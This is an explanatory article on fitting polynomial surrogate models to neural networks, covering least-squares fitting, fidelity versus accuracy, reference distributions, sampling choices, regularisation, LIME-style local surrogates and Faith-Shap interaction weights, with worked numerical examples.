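# Polynomial surrogates of neural networks: how to fit them and how far to trust them

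## What a polynomial surrogate is and what it can show

A polynomial surrogate of a neural network is a regression equation that imitates the network's outputs. To fit one, an analyst runs many inputs through the trained network, records the outputs, and uses these data to estimate an equation with linear, squared and pairwise-product terms. A network can have billions of weights, and a single weight seldom means anything. The equation has one coefficient per term, and analysts hope to learn from those coefficients how the network's output depends on its inputs.

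Whether the hope is justified depends on what the surrogate is compared with. It may match the true values in the data, the network's outputs, or the way the network computes those outputs, and matching one does not guarantee matching the others.

The equation was used in industrial experiments before it was applied to networks. Box and Wilson's 1951 paper, *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, proposed second-degree polynomials for finding good settings for an industrial process from a modest number of experiments. Statisticians call the fitted polynomial a response surface. A worked example in *Single response*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, uses 13 runs of a chemical process at different temperatures and durations. A linear model accounted for 53% of the variance in yield and a quadratic for 89%. The quadratic predicted a best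 attainable yield of 77.6%, and a confirmation run at those settings gave 76.5%.

The idea of fitting a simple model to a trained network took hold in the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree from the outputs. The same procedure works for a polynomial, with the network in place of the chemical process and queries in place of experiments. Queries take little compute, and a network normally returns the same output for the same input, so the polynomial's errors come from network behavior it cannot express rather than from measurement noise.

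### A small network and its full quadratic

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units in one direction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The final layer usually just takes a weighted sum. This sum is the prediction in a network that predicts a quantity, and in a classifier it is a logit, the score for a class before it is converted to a probability. The network function, $f$, maps the inputs to one chosen logit or prediction.

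Here is an invented network small enough to write out. It predicts a building's energy use from the outdoor temperature $x_1$ and the thermostat setting $x_2$, each coded as −1 (low), 0 (middle) or 1 (high). It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2$$

The first unit is active when the building needs cooling and the second when it needs heating. Together they give $f = |x_1 - x_2|$, the gap between the two temperatures.

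The surrogate, $g$, is a simpler model that an analyst fits to reproduce $f$. With $p$ inputs, the full quadratic is

$$g(x) = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_i b_{ii} x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} x_i x_j$$

The products $x_i x_j$ are the interaction terms, which let the effect of one input depend on the value of another. Without them, $g$ is an additive model, a sum of one function per input. In $g$, every pairwise interaction has the same shape, a product, but real interactions have other shapes too. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairwise interactions into linear, product-separable and non-product-separable forms, and a single product term can only approximate most of these. The gap $|x_1 - x_2|$ is an interaction that no quadratic reproduces exactly, because it has a sharp corner at zero and a quadratic is smooth.

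Statisticians count the full quadratic as a linear model because it is linear in its coefficients. Once the analyst has computed $x_1^2$ and $x_1 x_2$ for each case, they are further columns in a table, and $g$ is a weighted sum of columns. Ordinary linear regression therefore finds the coefficients directly, without a search that could stop at a poor solution.

A quadratic surrogate with $p$ inputs has one intercept, $p$ linear terms, $p$ squares and $p(p-1)/2$ products, for a total of $(p+1)(p+2)/2$ terms. That is 66 terms for 10 inputs and 5,151 for 100. For the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, it is 308,505, of which all but 1,569 are products. The analyst needs at least as many queries as terms to determine the coefficients, and 300,000 coefficients are too many to read one by one, so the analyst has to choose the inputs (and the scale on which to take the output) before fitting.

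### Least squares, R² and the reference distribution

Least squares picks the coefficients that make the average of $(f(x) - g(x))^2$ as small as possible. For the building, take all nine combinations of the two inputs and weight them equally. The best full quadratic is

$$g = \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{3}x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2^2 - x_1 x_2$$

Suppose also that the meter readings $y$ match the network's predictions in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, heavy cooling and heavy heating, the network predicts 2 units of energy, but the readings are 3 for cooling and 1 for heating.

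| Outdoors, thermostat | Meter reading $y$ | Network $f$ | Surrogate $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| One step apart (four combinations) | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| (1, −1), heavy cooling | 3 | 2 | 2.11 |
| (−1, 1), heavy heating | 1 | 2 | 2.11 |

Fidelity is the agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. The usual score for a numerical output is the R² to the network, the share of the variance of $f$ that $g$ explains:

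$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A surrogate that always returned the average of $f$ would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The quadratic above scores 0.91. Without its product term it would score 0.09, so nearly all of the fit comes from the interaction.

Both the average and the variance in that formula are taken over a distribution of inputs, called the reference distribution, and the score means little unless the reader knows which distribution was used. Suppose the records cover only the six combinations in which it is at least as warm outside as the thermostat setting. There the network function is $x_1 - x_2$, and least squares returns exactly that, with no squared or product terms and an R² of 1. Over all nine combinations, both linear coefficients were zero. The two equations would give a reader quite different ideas of the same network.

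Response-surface statisticians built this limit into the method early on. Box and Hunter, in *Multi-Factor Experimental Designs for Exploring Response Surfaces*, assume only that a polynomial represents the unknown function adequately within a limited region of interest. How well a surrogate fits a trained network also depends on the region. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, used the R² above to score linear surrogates of small ReLU networks. One of these networks predicted Californian house prices and was trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. Its surrogate scored about 0.65 in that range and at the high-income end, but 0.29 at the low-income end.

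Polynomials also quickly become inaccurate outside the region they were fitted on. At coded inputs of 3 and −3, the building network gives 6, but the quadratic gives 15.4.

### Comparing the surrogate with the data

Accuracy is the agreement of a model's predictions with the true targets. Scored against the meter readings, the building network has an R² of 0.71 and its surrogate 0.65, even though the surrogate's fidelity is 0.91. A full quadratic fitted directly to the meter readings reaches 0.84, better than the network. It contains two extra terms, $\tfrac{1}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2$, because cooling the building uses more energy than heating it. The network treats heating and cooling alike, so the directly fitted quadratic has a fidelity to the network of only 0.64. A regression on the labels describes the world, including whatever the network failed to learn about it, which is why $g$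 is fitted to $f$ instead.

Fitting to $f$ also has the practical advantage that the surrogate's training data needs no labels. In the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, an article that works through car-insurance pricing, the recipe is to train the complex model, record its predictions on a second dataset, and train the simple model to match those predictions. The analyst can make the second dataset as large as the supply of realistic inputs allows.

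Fidelity and accuracy can differ on real data. On a set of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's network had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model fitted to those costs had an R² of 0.78. The linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92 but an accuracy of 0.67. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over a linear model comes from the part of its function that the surrogate leaves out.

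That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than the plain linear model. A least-squares surrogate fitted and scored on the same cases does worse than a directly fitted model of the same form only if the network's errors contain a pattern that a model of that form could have captured. (In the building, the pattern is the unequal cost of heating and cooling.) So either the insurance network made errors that a linear regression could have corrected, or the surrogate was fitted and scored on different cases. The figure of 0.67 reflects that network and that test as much as surrogates in general.

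Craven and Shavlik found the opposite ordering. They defined accuracy as the percentage of test cases a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree and the network agree. On heart-disease data, accuracy was 84.5% for their network, 81.8% for the extracted tree, and 71.0% for a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data. The extracted tree may have beaten the standard one partly because TREPAN could query the network for as many extra examples as it needed, whereas an ordinary tree runs short of data towards its lower branches. On a set of DNA sequences, the extracted tree had 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity, so it matched the correct classes slightly more often than it matched the network.

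A surrogate is guaranteed to have the same accuracy as the network only if the two agree on every input. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network into a list of rules that always gives the same answer, so the list has the network's accuracy. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call such exact copies faithful surrogates and distinguish them from empirical ones, which approximately match the original on a finite set of cases. A polynomial surrogate of a ReLU network is nearly always empirical.

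Which score matters depends on the user's aim. Fidelity is enough for summarising the network's behaviour on familiar inputs, but learning about the building also requires accuracy. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, called this second aim discovery. A surrogate serves it only to the extent that the network represents the building correctly.

### Comparing it with what the network does to its inputs

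Input dependence is how the network's output changes when someone changes chosen inputs. For example, a facilities manager might ask what the network would predict if the thermostat setting changed and the weather stayed the same. A surrogate with high fidelity may not help answer such a question.

Suppose the building's occupants always turn the thermostat down when it is hot and up when it is cold, so that $x_2 = -x_1$ in every record. Only three combinations then occur, and on them the network gives 2, 0 and 2. Each of these polynomials reproduces those outputs perfectly:

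$$g_A = 2x_1^2, \qquad g_B = 2x_2^2, \qquad g_C = -2x_1x_2$$

$g_A$ depends only on the weather, and $g_B$ only on the thermostat. When the day stays hot and the thermostat moves from low to high, the network's prediction falls from 2 to 0. Both $g_A$ and $g_B$ stay at 2, and $g_C$ drops to −2, an impossible amount of energy. All three have an R² of 1 but get this change wrong. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the records never contain a hot day with a high setting. The analyst has to query the network on that combination. The quadratic fitted to all nine combinations gets the change right, falling from 2.11 to 0.11, because its reference distribution included both settings on hot days.

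Vidal and Ferry note the same problem among models trained on data, where for many tasks several models predict about equally well but rely on different features. Surrogates also have this problem whenever the inputs are correlated.

A user may also want an account of the computation itself. The mechanism is the intermediate computation by which the network turns inputs into an output, and here even a perfect match on every input leaves the question open. Consider a second network for the same building:

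$$f = 2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 2)$$

The second network gives the same output as the first on all nine combinations, so least squares produces the same surrogate for both. Unlike the first, it has no unit for heating. If an engineer disables $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, a unit both networks contain, the prediction for heavy cooling changes from 2 to 0 in the first network and from 2 to −2 in the second. The quadratic surrogate has no term for a hidden unit, so an engineer could not have predicted either result from its coefficients.

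*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate built to answer a chosen set of causal questions about the network's internal activations. A polynomial in the inputs can answer questions about changes to the inputs, if its reference distribution covers the changed inputs. But to answer questions about the activations, the analyst has to work from the network's weights or intervene on its units.

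## Fitting the polynomial to the network's answers

An analyst can fit a polynomial surrogate to any network they can query, even without access to its weights. They choose which output to imitate and which inputs to vary, draw values for those inputs, and run the network on them. They then centre and scale the inputs, compute their squares and products, run a regression, and test the resulting equation on new queries. The regression is routine, but the steps before it require most of the judgement. Two analysts who make different choices in those steps can get very different equations from the same network without either making a mistake.

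### Choosing the output

When a network predicts a quantity, the polynomial usually approximates the prediction itself. If inputs multiply each other's effects, as they often do for prices and insurance costs, the logarithm of the prediction is easier to fit because it turns products into sums. For a classifier, the polynomial can approximate either the logit or the probability, and this choice can create or remove an interaction between inputs.

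Suppose an invented classifier has two on/off switches as inputs. Its logit starts at −4, and each switch adds 2.

| Switches on | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |
| Either one | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0 | 0.50 |

The interaction between the two switches is the output with both on, minus the outputs with each on alone, plus the output with neither on. For the logit this gives 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. For the probability it gives 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.28, which is larger than the effect of either switch alone. The network only adds the two effects in the logit, so the interaction in the probability comes from the S-shaped function that converts one to the other, which is nearly flat at −4 and steep at 0. The sign of the interaction also depends on the starting point. If the logit starts at −1, the same two switches have an interaction of −0.24 in the probability,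 because the curve flattens out again at the top.

The logit can also have an interaction when the probability has none. If either switch alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and both together raise it to 0.5, the two effects on the probability add, but the logit has an interaction of −0.50.

The logit is the better default for studying how a network combines its inputs. The final layer computes it by plain addition, and it has no upper or lower limit, whereas a polynomial fitted to probabilities can return impossible values such as 1.3. One reason to fit the probability instead is that the user may act on it. Another is that least squares on logits penalizes predicting −9 instead of −12 as much as predicting 1.5 instead of −1.5, although the probability changes by about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. If most inputs lie far from the decision boundary, a logit polynomial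 may fit them well but fit the inputs near the boundary poorly.

With more than two classes, a single logit is also ambiguous, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two classes' logits doesn't have this problem.

### Choosing and sampling the inputs

Because the number of terms grows with the square of the number of inputs, the analyst often includes only some inputs in the polynomial. The analyst can fix the others at typical values, but the equation then holds only at those values. If the others vary too, the equation describes an average over them, and their influence remains in the error.

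The spread of the queries matters as much as the list of inputs. Take a network function of one input, $f(x) = x^3$, and fit a straight line to it on queries spread evenly over $[-a, a]$. The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{a^4/5}{a^2/3} = 0.6\,a^2$$

The fitted line has a slope of 0.6 on $[-1, 1]$ and 2.4 on $[-2, 2]$. R² is 0.84 on both intervals because $a$ cancels out of it, so it does not reflect the fourfold difference in slope. Adding a squared term would not change the fit, because $x^3$ is antisymmetric about zero and the best coefficient for $x^2$ is therefore exactly zero.

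Queries commonly come from four sources. One is real records, which keep the fit to inputs the network will receive in use. But the supply of records is limited, and when inputs are correlated, the regression may not be able to separate their effects. For example, if a building's occupants always turned the thermostat down on hot days and up on cold ones, the regression may not be able to distinguish the effect of the thermostat setting from that of the outdoor temperature.

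Shuffling each column of the data independently solves that problem. Each input keeps its own distribution but is no longer linked to the others, so all nine combinations appear in the building. However, some rows become absurd, such as a house with six bedrooms and three rooms. The network wasn't trained on such houses, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but the regression still includes them.

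An analyst who has no data and knows only roughly each input's mean and spread can draw independent Gaussian samples. These are unlimited in number and mathematically convenient, but they represent skewed or bounded inputs poorly, and a few always fall in the far tails. The remaining option is to query the network only near one case. The resulting polynomial often fits better, but it approximates the network only in that neighbourhood.

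The building network, $f = |x_1 - x_2|$, shows how much the source can matter. Let both inputs take any value instead of only −1, 0 and 1:

| Source of the queries | Coefficient of each square | Coefficient of the product | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine original combinations | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.91 |
| Even spread from −1 to 1 | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.92 |
| Independent Gaussians with the same means and variances as the even spread | 0.49 | −0.98 | 0.88 |
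| A small square around (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The linear coefficients are 1 and −1 in the last row and zero in the others. All four equations are correct least-squares fits to the same network. The sensible choice is the source that resembles the inputs the user wants to ask about. When that is unclear, it is worth fitting on two sources and trusting only the coefficients that stay roughly the same.

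### Centring, scaling and building the terms

The analyst should centre each input by subtracting its mean, and scale it by dividing by its standard deviation, before computing squares and products. If a temperature runs evenly from 10 to 30 degrees, its correlation with its square is 0.99, and a regression can hardly separate their effects. Once the analyst subtracts the mean of 20, the correlation is zero.

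With ordinary least squares, shifting or rescaling the inputs changes the coefficients and what they mean but not the predictions, because it turns one full quadratic into another. Scaling affects the predictions only when the regression penalises large coefficients, since the size of a coefficient depends on whether the input is in metres or millimetres. With such a penalty, the analyst should also scale the squares and products after computing them.

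Multiplying columns then produces the terms. An on/off input coded as 0 or 1 needs no squared term, because it equals its own square.

### How many queries to run

If the network were exactly quadratic, it would be enough to run as many queries as the polynomial has terms. With a real network, a polynomial fitted to so few queries would match the network's answer at each query but be inaccurate between them.

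Suppose ordinary least squares is used to fit a quadratic with $m$ terms to the network's answers on $n$ queries. When many inputs vary at once, the part of the network that no quadratic can express behaves roughly like random noise. The fit's squared error is then about $(n-m)/n$ times that of the best possible quadratic on the queries used in the fit, and about $n/(n-m)$ times on fresh ones. For example, a quadratic in 10 inputs has 66 terms. If the best possible one has an R² of 0.91, a fit to 132 queries would have an R² of about 0.96 on those queries and about 0.82 on fresh ones. With 660 queries, the two values would be about 0.92 and 0.90. Ten queries per term is a reasonable target, and more is better if compute allows.

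Scoring the surrogate on fresh queries, drawn from the same source after the fit is complete, helps detect overfitting. Heiß and colleagues report R² values of 0.999 or higher for their smooth surrogates on the points used to fit them, but warn that such scores cannot reveal overfitting. Fresh queries are usually easy to obtain, so an analyst seldom has a good reason to omit them.

Higher-degree polynomials make the shortage worse. With eight inputs, a quadratic has 45 terms, a polynomial of degree four has 495, and one of degree five has 1,287. *Neural Network Surrogate and Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) reports an example in which polynomials were fitted to a physical simulation of a spinal disc rather than to a network. After training on 1,024 simulated cases, the polynomials of degree four and five had average errors of 0.49 and 0.53 on test cases, compared with 0.10 for a neural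 network trained on the same cases. The paper attributes the polynomials' errors to overfitting.

### Ordinary least squares, ridge and lasso

Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error alone. Ridge regression and the lasso add a penalty on the size of the coefficients, usually leaving out the intercept:

$$\text{ridge:}\quad \mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] + \lambda \sum_k b_k^2 \qquad\qquad \text{lasso:}\quad \mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] + \lambda \sum_k |b_k|$$

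Here $b_k$ runs over all the terms. The analyst sets the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, usually by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on queries set aside for this purpose. Ridge shrinks all the coefficients towards zero but keeps every term. When two columns are nearly identical, it divides the effect between them. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which shortens the equation. When two columns are nearly identical, it tends to keep one, but may keep the other when fitted to a new batch of queries.

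In most of statistics, a penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting measurement noise, which a network's outputs normally don't contain. An analyst who can easily run more queries can control overfitting that way, then use ordinary least squares to fit the coefficients without shrinking them. Ridge and the lasso are useful when queries are limited or when the polynomial has more terms than there are queries.

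A shorter equation is easier to read but can be misleading. For the building network with evenly spread inputs, the full quadratic has coefficients of 0.5 on each square and −1.2 on the product. If the columns are scaled to equal variance and the lasso penalty takes 0.15 off the size of each scaled coefficient, both squares drop out, the product's coefficient shrinks from −1.2 to −0.75 in the original units, and the R² falls from 0.92 to 0.62. Refitting the remaining product by ordinary least squares undoes the shrinkage and raises the R² to 0.72, but the squares are still missing. A reader of the shortened equation would conclude that the output is constant along the line $x_2 = 0$, where it is actually $|x_1|$.

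Some analysts leave out the squared terms to save columns or because they only care about interactions. This is risky when inputs are correlated. Suppose the network computes $f = x_1^2$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two inputs are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.5. A regression with the linear terms and the product, but no squares, gives $x_1 x_2$ a coefficient of 0.8 and an R² of 0.4. This interaction is spurious, and appears only because the product is correlated with the missing square. With the squares included, the product's coefficient is zero and the fit is perfect.

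The other danger is that the surrogate misses an effect completely. Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of $x \sin x$ for $x$ between −4 and 4, and the network learned the curve with an R² of 0.98. The linear surrogate's fidelity was −0.01, because the curve is symmetric about zero and the best straight line through it is flat. Adding a squared term would explain about 43% of the variance on evenly spread inputs.

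With many inputs, the squared terms are a small share of the polynomial, so leaving them out does little to shrink it. If there are too many terms, it is usually better to study fewer inputs.

### Fitting around a single case

When no single equation fits well over the whole range, an analyst can fit one around a particular case. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this as reducing coverage to get a better trade-off between fidelity and complexity. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME's surrogate is linear, but fitting a local quadratic requires the same decisions about where to query the network and how to weight its answers.

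*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) describes how LIME fits a surrogate. LIME draws its queries from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of where the case of interest lies. For a classifier, it records the predicted probabilities. It then fits a ridge regression in which queries closer to the case get more weight.

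The default version for tables works with ranges of values instead of the values themselves. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse it in detail. The program divides each input's range into four bins with equal shares of the data. For every query it picks a bin at random for each input and draws a value from inside it. The regression uses only a yes or no for each input: whether its value fell in the same bin as the case. If $k$ inputs fell in a different bin, the query has the weight

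$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. By default the width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. Putting this into the formula, a query in which every single input has left its bin still has a weight of 0.41, however many inputs there are. The default "neighbourhood" is therefore most of the dataset.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if the function is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and an input that the function ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Their analysis also implies that all cases in the same set of bins get the same explanation, but two very similar cases on either side of a bin boundary can get completely different ones.

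#### The width of the neighbourhood

The width of the query range can change a coefficient's sign. For example, if the function $x^3 - 0.6x$ is queried evenly from $-a$ to $a$, the best-fitting line has slope $0.6a^2 - 0.6$. That is −0.45 for $a = 0.5$, zero for $a = 1$, and 1.8 for $a = 2$. An analyst who used $a = 1$ would conclude that the input has no effect. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that an unlucky width can likewise set the coefficient of an important input to zero in LIME.

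A narrow neighbourhood usually gives a better fit, because most smooth functions are nearly straight over a short range. A wide one gives steadier coefficients, because widely spaced points determine a slope more precisely than closely spaced ones. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports both effects on a toy dataset: as the width grew, the R² fell and the coefficients varied less between runs. The R² does not always fall with width. For example, for $x^3$ around zero, it is 0.84 at every width. Unstable coefficients are easier to correct than a poor fit, since the analyst can run more queries.

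A very narrow width causes a separate problem in LIME. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained the predictions of a classifier trained on wine data and found that every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1. LIME had drawn its queries from a wide area, so the weighting left almost no weight on any point except the case itself, and a slope can't be estimated from one point. Their remedy is to draw the queries close to the case and weight them equally. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients then approach the function's gradient, its rate of change with respect to each input at that point.

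A ReLU network is made of exactly linear pieces joined at corners. If the neighbourhood is small enough to fit within one piece, a quadratic surrogate fitted there has coefficients of zero on all its squares and products, as it did for the building around (0.5, −0.5). It can detect an interaction there only if the queries fall on both sides of a corner.

The fit also depends on where the neighbourhood is centred. Laugel and colleagues argue that because LIME samples widely, inputs that matter across the whole dataset can obscure those that matter near the case being explained. They compared default LIME with a narrower version and with a linear model fitted around the nearest point on the classifier's decision boundary. On credit data, the scores for agreement with the classifier near the case were 0.67, 0.70 and 0.85, respectively. On tennis data, narrowing LIME's sampling lowered the score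 slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, while sampling around the boundary point raised it to 0.98.

### Non-linear local surrogates

Several recent papers replace LIME's linear model with something more flexible. The gains are often large, but part of them comes from better sampling.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) draw queries close to the case being explained and fit a model made of straight segments, with products between them to allow for interactions. They tested it on five datasets and three types of classifier, scoring each surrogate on 50,000 fresh queries. On average, their surrogate's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits an ordinary linear model, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. The non-linear surrogate's error was 32% lower than LEMON's.

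The results for neural networks vary a lot between datasets. At LIME's default width, the non-linear surrogate reduced LEMON's error from 0.273 to 0.202 on the wine data but raised it from 0.228 to 0.287 on the breast cancer data. LIME's error on the breast cancer network was 0.985. The outputs were probabilities, so an equation that always returned 0.5 would have had an error of at most 0.5.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, used a network with four hidden layers and compared three local surrogates: a linear model, a decision tree, and a "neural" decision tree that replaces the tree's abrupt splits with gradual ones. These are some of the R² values to the network:

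| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The neural tree had the highest R² on seven of the eight datasets. On Ames Housing the linear model fit much better, so flexibility alone doesn't guarantee a better fit. The neural tree's explanations varied more between runs than the linear model's. On the digits data, repeated explanations of the same case had an average similarity of 0.98 for the linear model and 0.82 for the neural tree, where 1 means identical directions.

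A formula can be more flexible than a line and still be short enough to read. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) searches for local formulas built from sums, products, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. At one point in the California Housing data, it found $-0.36x_2 + 1.43x_0/x_5$. Across five such points, the formulas' R² values ranged from −0.18 to 0.81, compared with −74.08 to −6.64 for LIME.

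LIME's scores are so low partly because of how the test worked. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which spread the queries over the whole dataset, and then scored it on 500 fresh queries from a narrow Gaussian around each point. The formula search used queries from that same region. The network's output varies little over such a small region, so a surrogate that is off by a constant amount can have a very negative R². The formulas look better than LIME here, but the test doesn't show how much of that comes from using a flexible formula and how much from sampling in the right place. Three of the five formulas also had an R² below zero, so at those points the average of the network's outputs would have been a better prediction.

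LIME can also do badly in ordinary engineering use. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applied it to networks for energy systems, using 5,000 queries per explanation by default. LIME worked well for detecting faults but poorly for predicting energy use, which depended on building type in a strongly non-linear way.

None of these surrogates is a full quadratic. Shrestha and colleagues mention a quadratic one, QLIME, which Bramhall and colleagues proposed in 2020, but caution that this kind of extra fidelity may reduce interpretability. Unlike a tree, a quadratic contains the linear model as a special case, so given enough queries from the right region, it should at least match the linear model on data like Ames Housing, where both trees fell short. It may do less well on California Housing, where the decision tree's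 high score suggests that the network's output changes in steps. The quadratic would also have 45 coefficients for that dataset's eight inputs, compared with nine for a linear model, and the analyst would have to read a new set for every case.

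## Pairwise models for words, DNA letters and switched-off parts

Some inputs are either present or absent, such as a word in a review or a particular letter at a position in a DNA sequence. A network's own components are also either present or absent if an experimenter can switch them off. An analyst can code each of these as 1 or 0, run the network on many combinations, and fit a polynomial to the outputs. Since $x^2 = x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, the full quadratic is a pairwise model, with an intercept, one term per input and one term per pair.

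### Coefficients as differences between outputs

With two inputs, a pairwise model reproduces the network exactly. If $f_{10}$ is the output with only the first input on, and the other subscripts work the same way, then

$$f = f_{00} + (f_{10}-f_{00})\,x_1 + (f_{01}-f_{00})\,x_2 + (f_{11}-f_{10}-f_{01}+f_{00})\,x_1x_2$$

The product's coefficient is the interaction from the two-switch example, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects. For example, a sentiment classifier's logit for "positive" might be 0 when "not" and "bad" are both hidden, −1 when only "not" is visible, −2 when only "bad" is visible, and 1 when both are visible. The joint effect is 1 and the single effects sum to −3, so the product's coefficient is 1 − (−3) = 4.

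An exact polynomial in $n$ inputs may also need every product of three or more inputs, for a total of $2^n$ terms. A pairwise model leaves those products out, and fitting it by least squares spreads part of their contribution over the remaining terms.

The simplest case is a three-way AND, $f = x_1x_2x_3$, which is 1 when all three inputs are on and 0 otherwise. With all eight settings weighted equally, the best pairwise model is

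$$g = \tfrac18 - \tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3) + \tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$$

| Inputs on | Network | Best additive model | Best pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1/4 | 1/8 |
| One (three settings) | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Two (three settings) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| All three | 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

The pairwise model is wrong by 1/8 at every setting, so its mean squared error is 1/64. The variance of $f$ is 7/64, so the model's R² is 6/7, or about 0.86. The additive model's R² is 3/7.

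The equation describes effects that the network doesn't have, even though its R² of 0.86 would satisfy many analysts. In the equation, each input on its own lowers the output by 1/4, and each pair adds an extra 1/2. In the network, the inputs have no effect unless all three are present.

Under equal weighting, a pair's coefficient is its pairwise effect averaged over all settings of the other inputs. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, that effect is 0 when $x_3$ is off and 1 when it is on, so the coefficient is 1/2. The negative single terms offset the pair terms so that each input's average effect matches the true value of 1/4.

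The pairwise model doesn't show the sign of the missing three-way effect. For example, one function outputs 1/4, −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 when zero, one, two and three inputs are on. Its three-way coefficient is −1 instead of 1, but least squares gives it the same pairwise model with the same R².

Longer combinations are harder to approximate. The best pairwise model explains 67% of the variance of a four-way AND and 48% of a five-way one.

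Recoding each input as −1 or 1 makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The AND then becomes

$$f = \tfrac18\,(1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3), \qquad z_i = 2x_i - 1$$

These terms are uncorrelated when all settings are weighted equally, so dropping one leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Each term explains a share of the variance proportional to its squared coefficient. A pairwise model of the AND omits the triple product and so misses one seventh of the variance. In 0/1 coding, by contrast, adding the pairwise terms to the additive model changes each single coefficient from 1/4 to −1/4.

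### Faith-Shap and the choice of weights

An analyst can weight some settings more than others when fitting the polynomial. For explaining one prediction, an exact fit on the complete input may matter more than a close fit on inputs with half their words missing.

The best-known weights come from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each adds on average, over all the orders in which they could have joined. SHAP, a popular explanation method, applies this to a network by treating the inputs as team members and the output as the winnings. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the Shapley value to interactions by building on the fact that it is also the solution to a weighted regression. For a set $S$ of inputs that are on, and a polynomial with products of at most $\ell$ inputs, they minimise

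$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(f(S) - \sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell} b_T\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The inner sum is the polynomial's prediction, because a product equals 1 only when all its inputs are on. The weight is infinite when all inputs are on or all are off, so the polynomial has to match the network exactly in those two cases. Among the other settings, those closest to all on or all off get the most weight. With ten inputs, a setting with one input on has 70 times the weight of a setting with five on.

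A set of axioms justifies these weights. Linearity means that the coefficients for a sum of two functions are the sums of their coefficients. Symmetry means that interchangeable inputs get equal coefficients, and the dummy axiom sets the coefficient to zero in every term containing an input that has no effect. Efficiency means that all the coefficients sum to the difference between the output with everything on and the output with everything off. For an additive model, only the Shapley values satisfy these axioms. Once the model includes pairs, many sets of coefficients do. Tsai and colleagues also require the coefficients to solve a weighted regression of this kind, and prove that only one set meets all the requirements.

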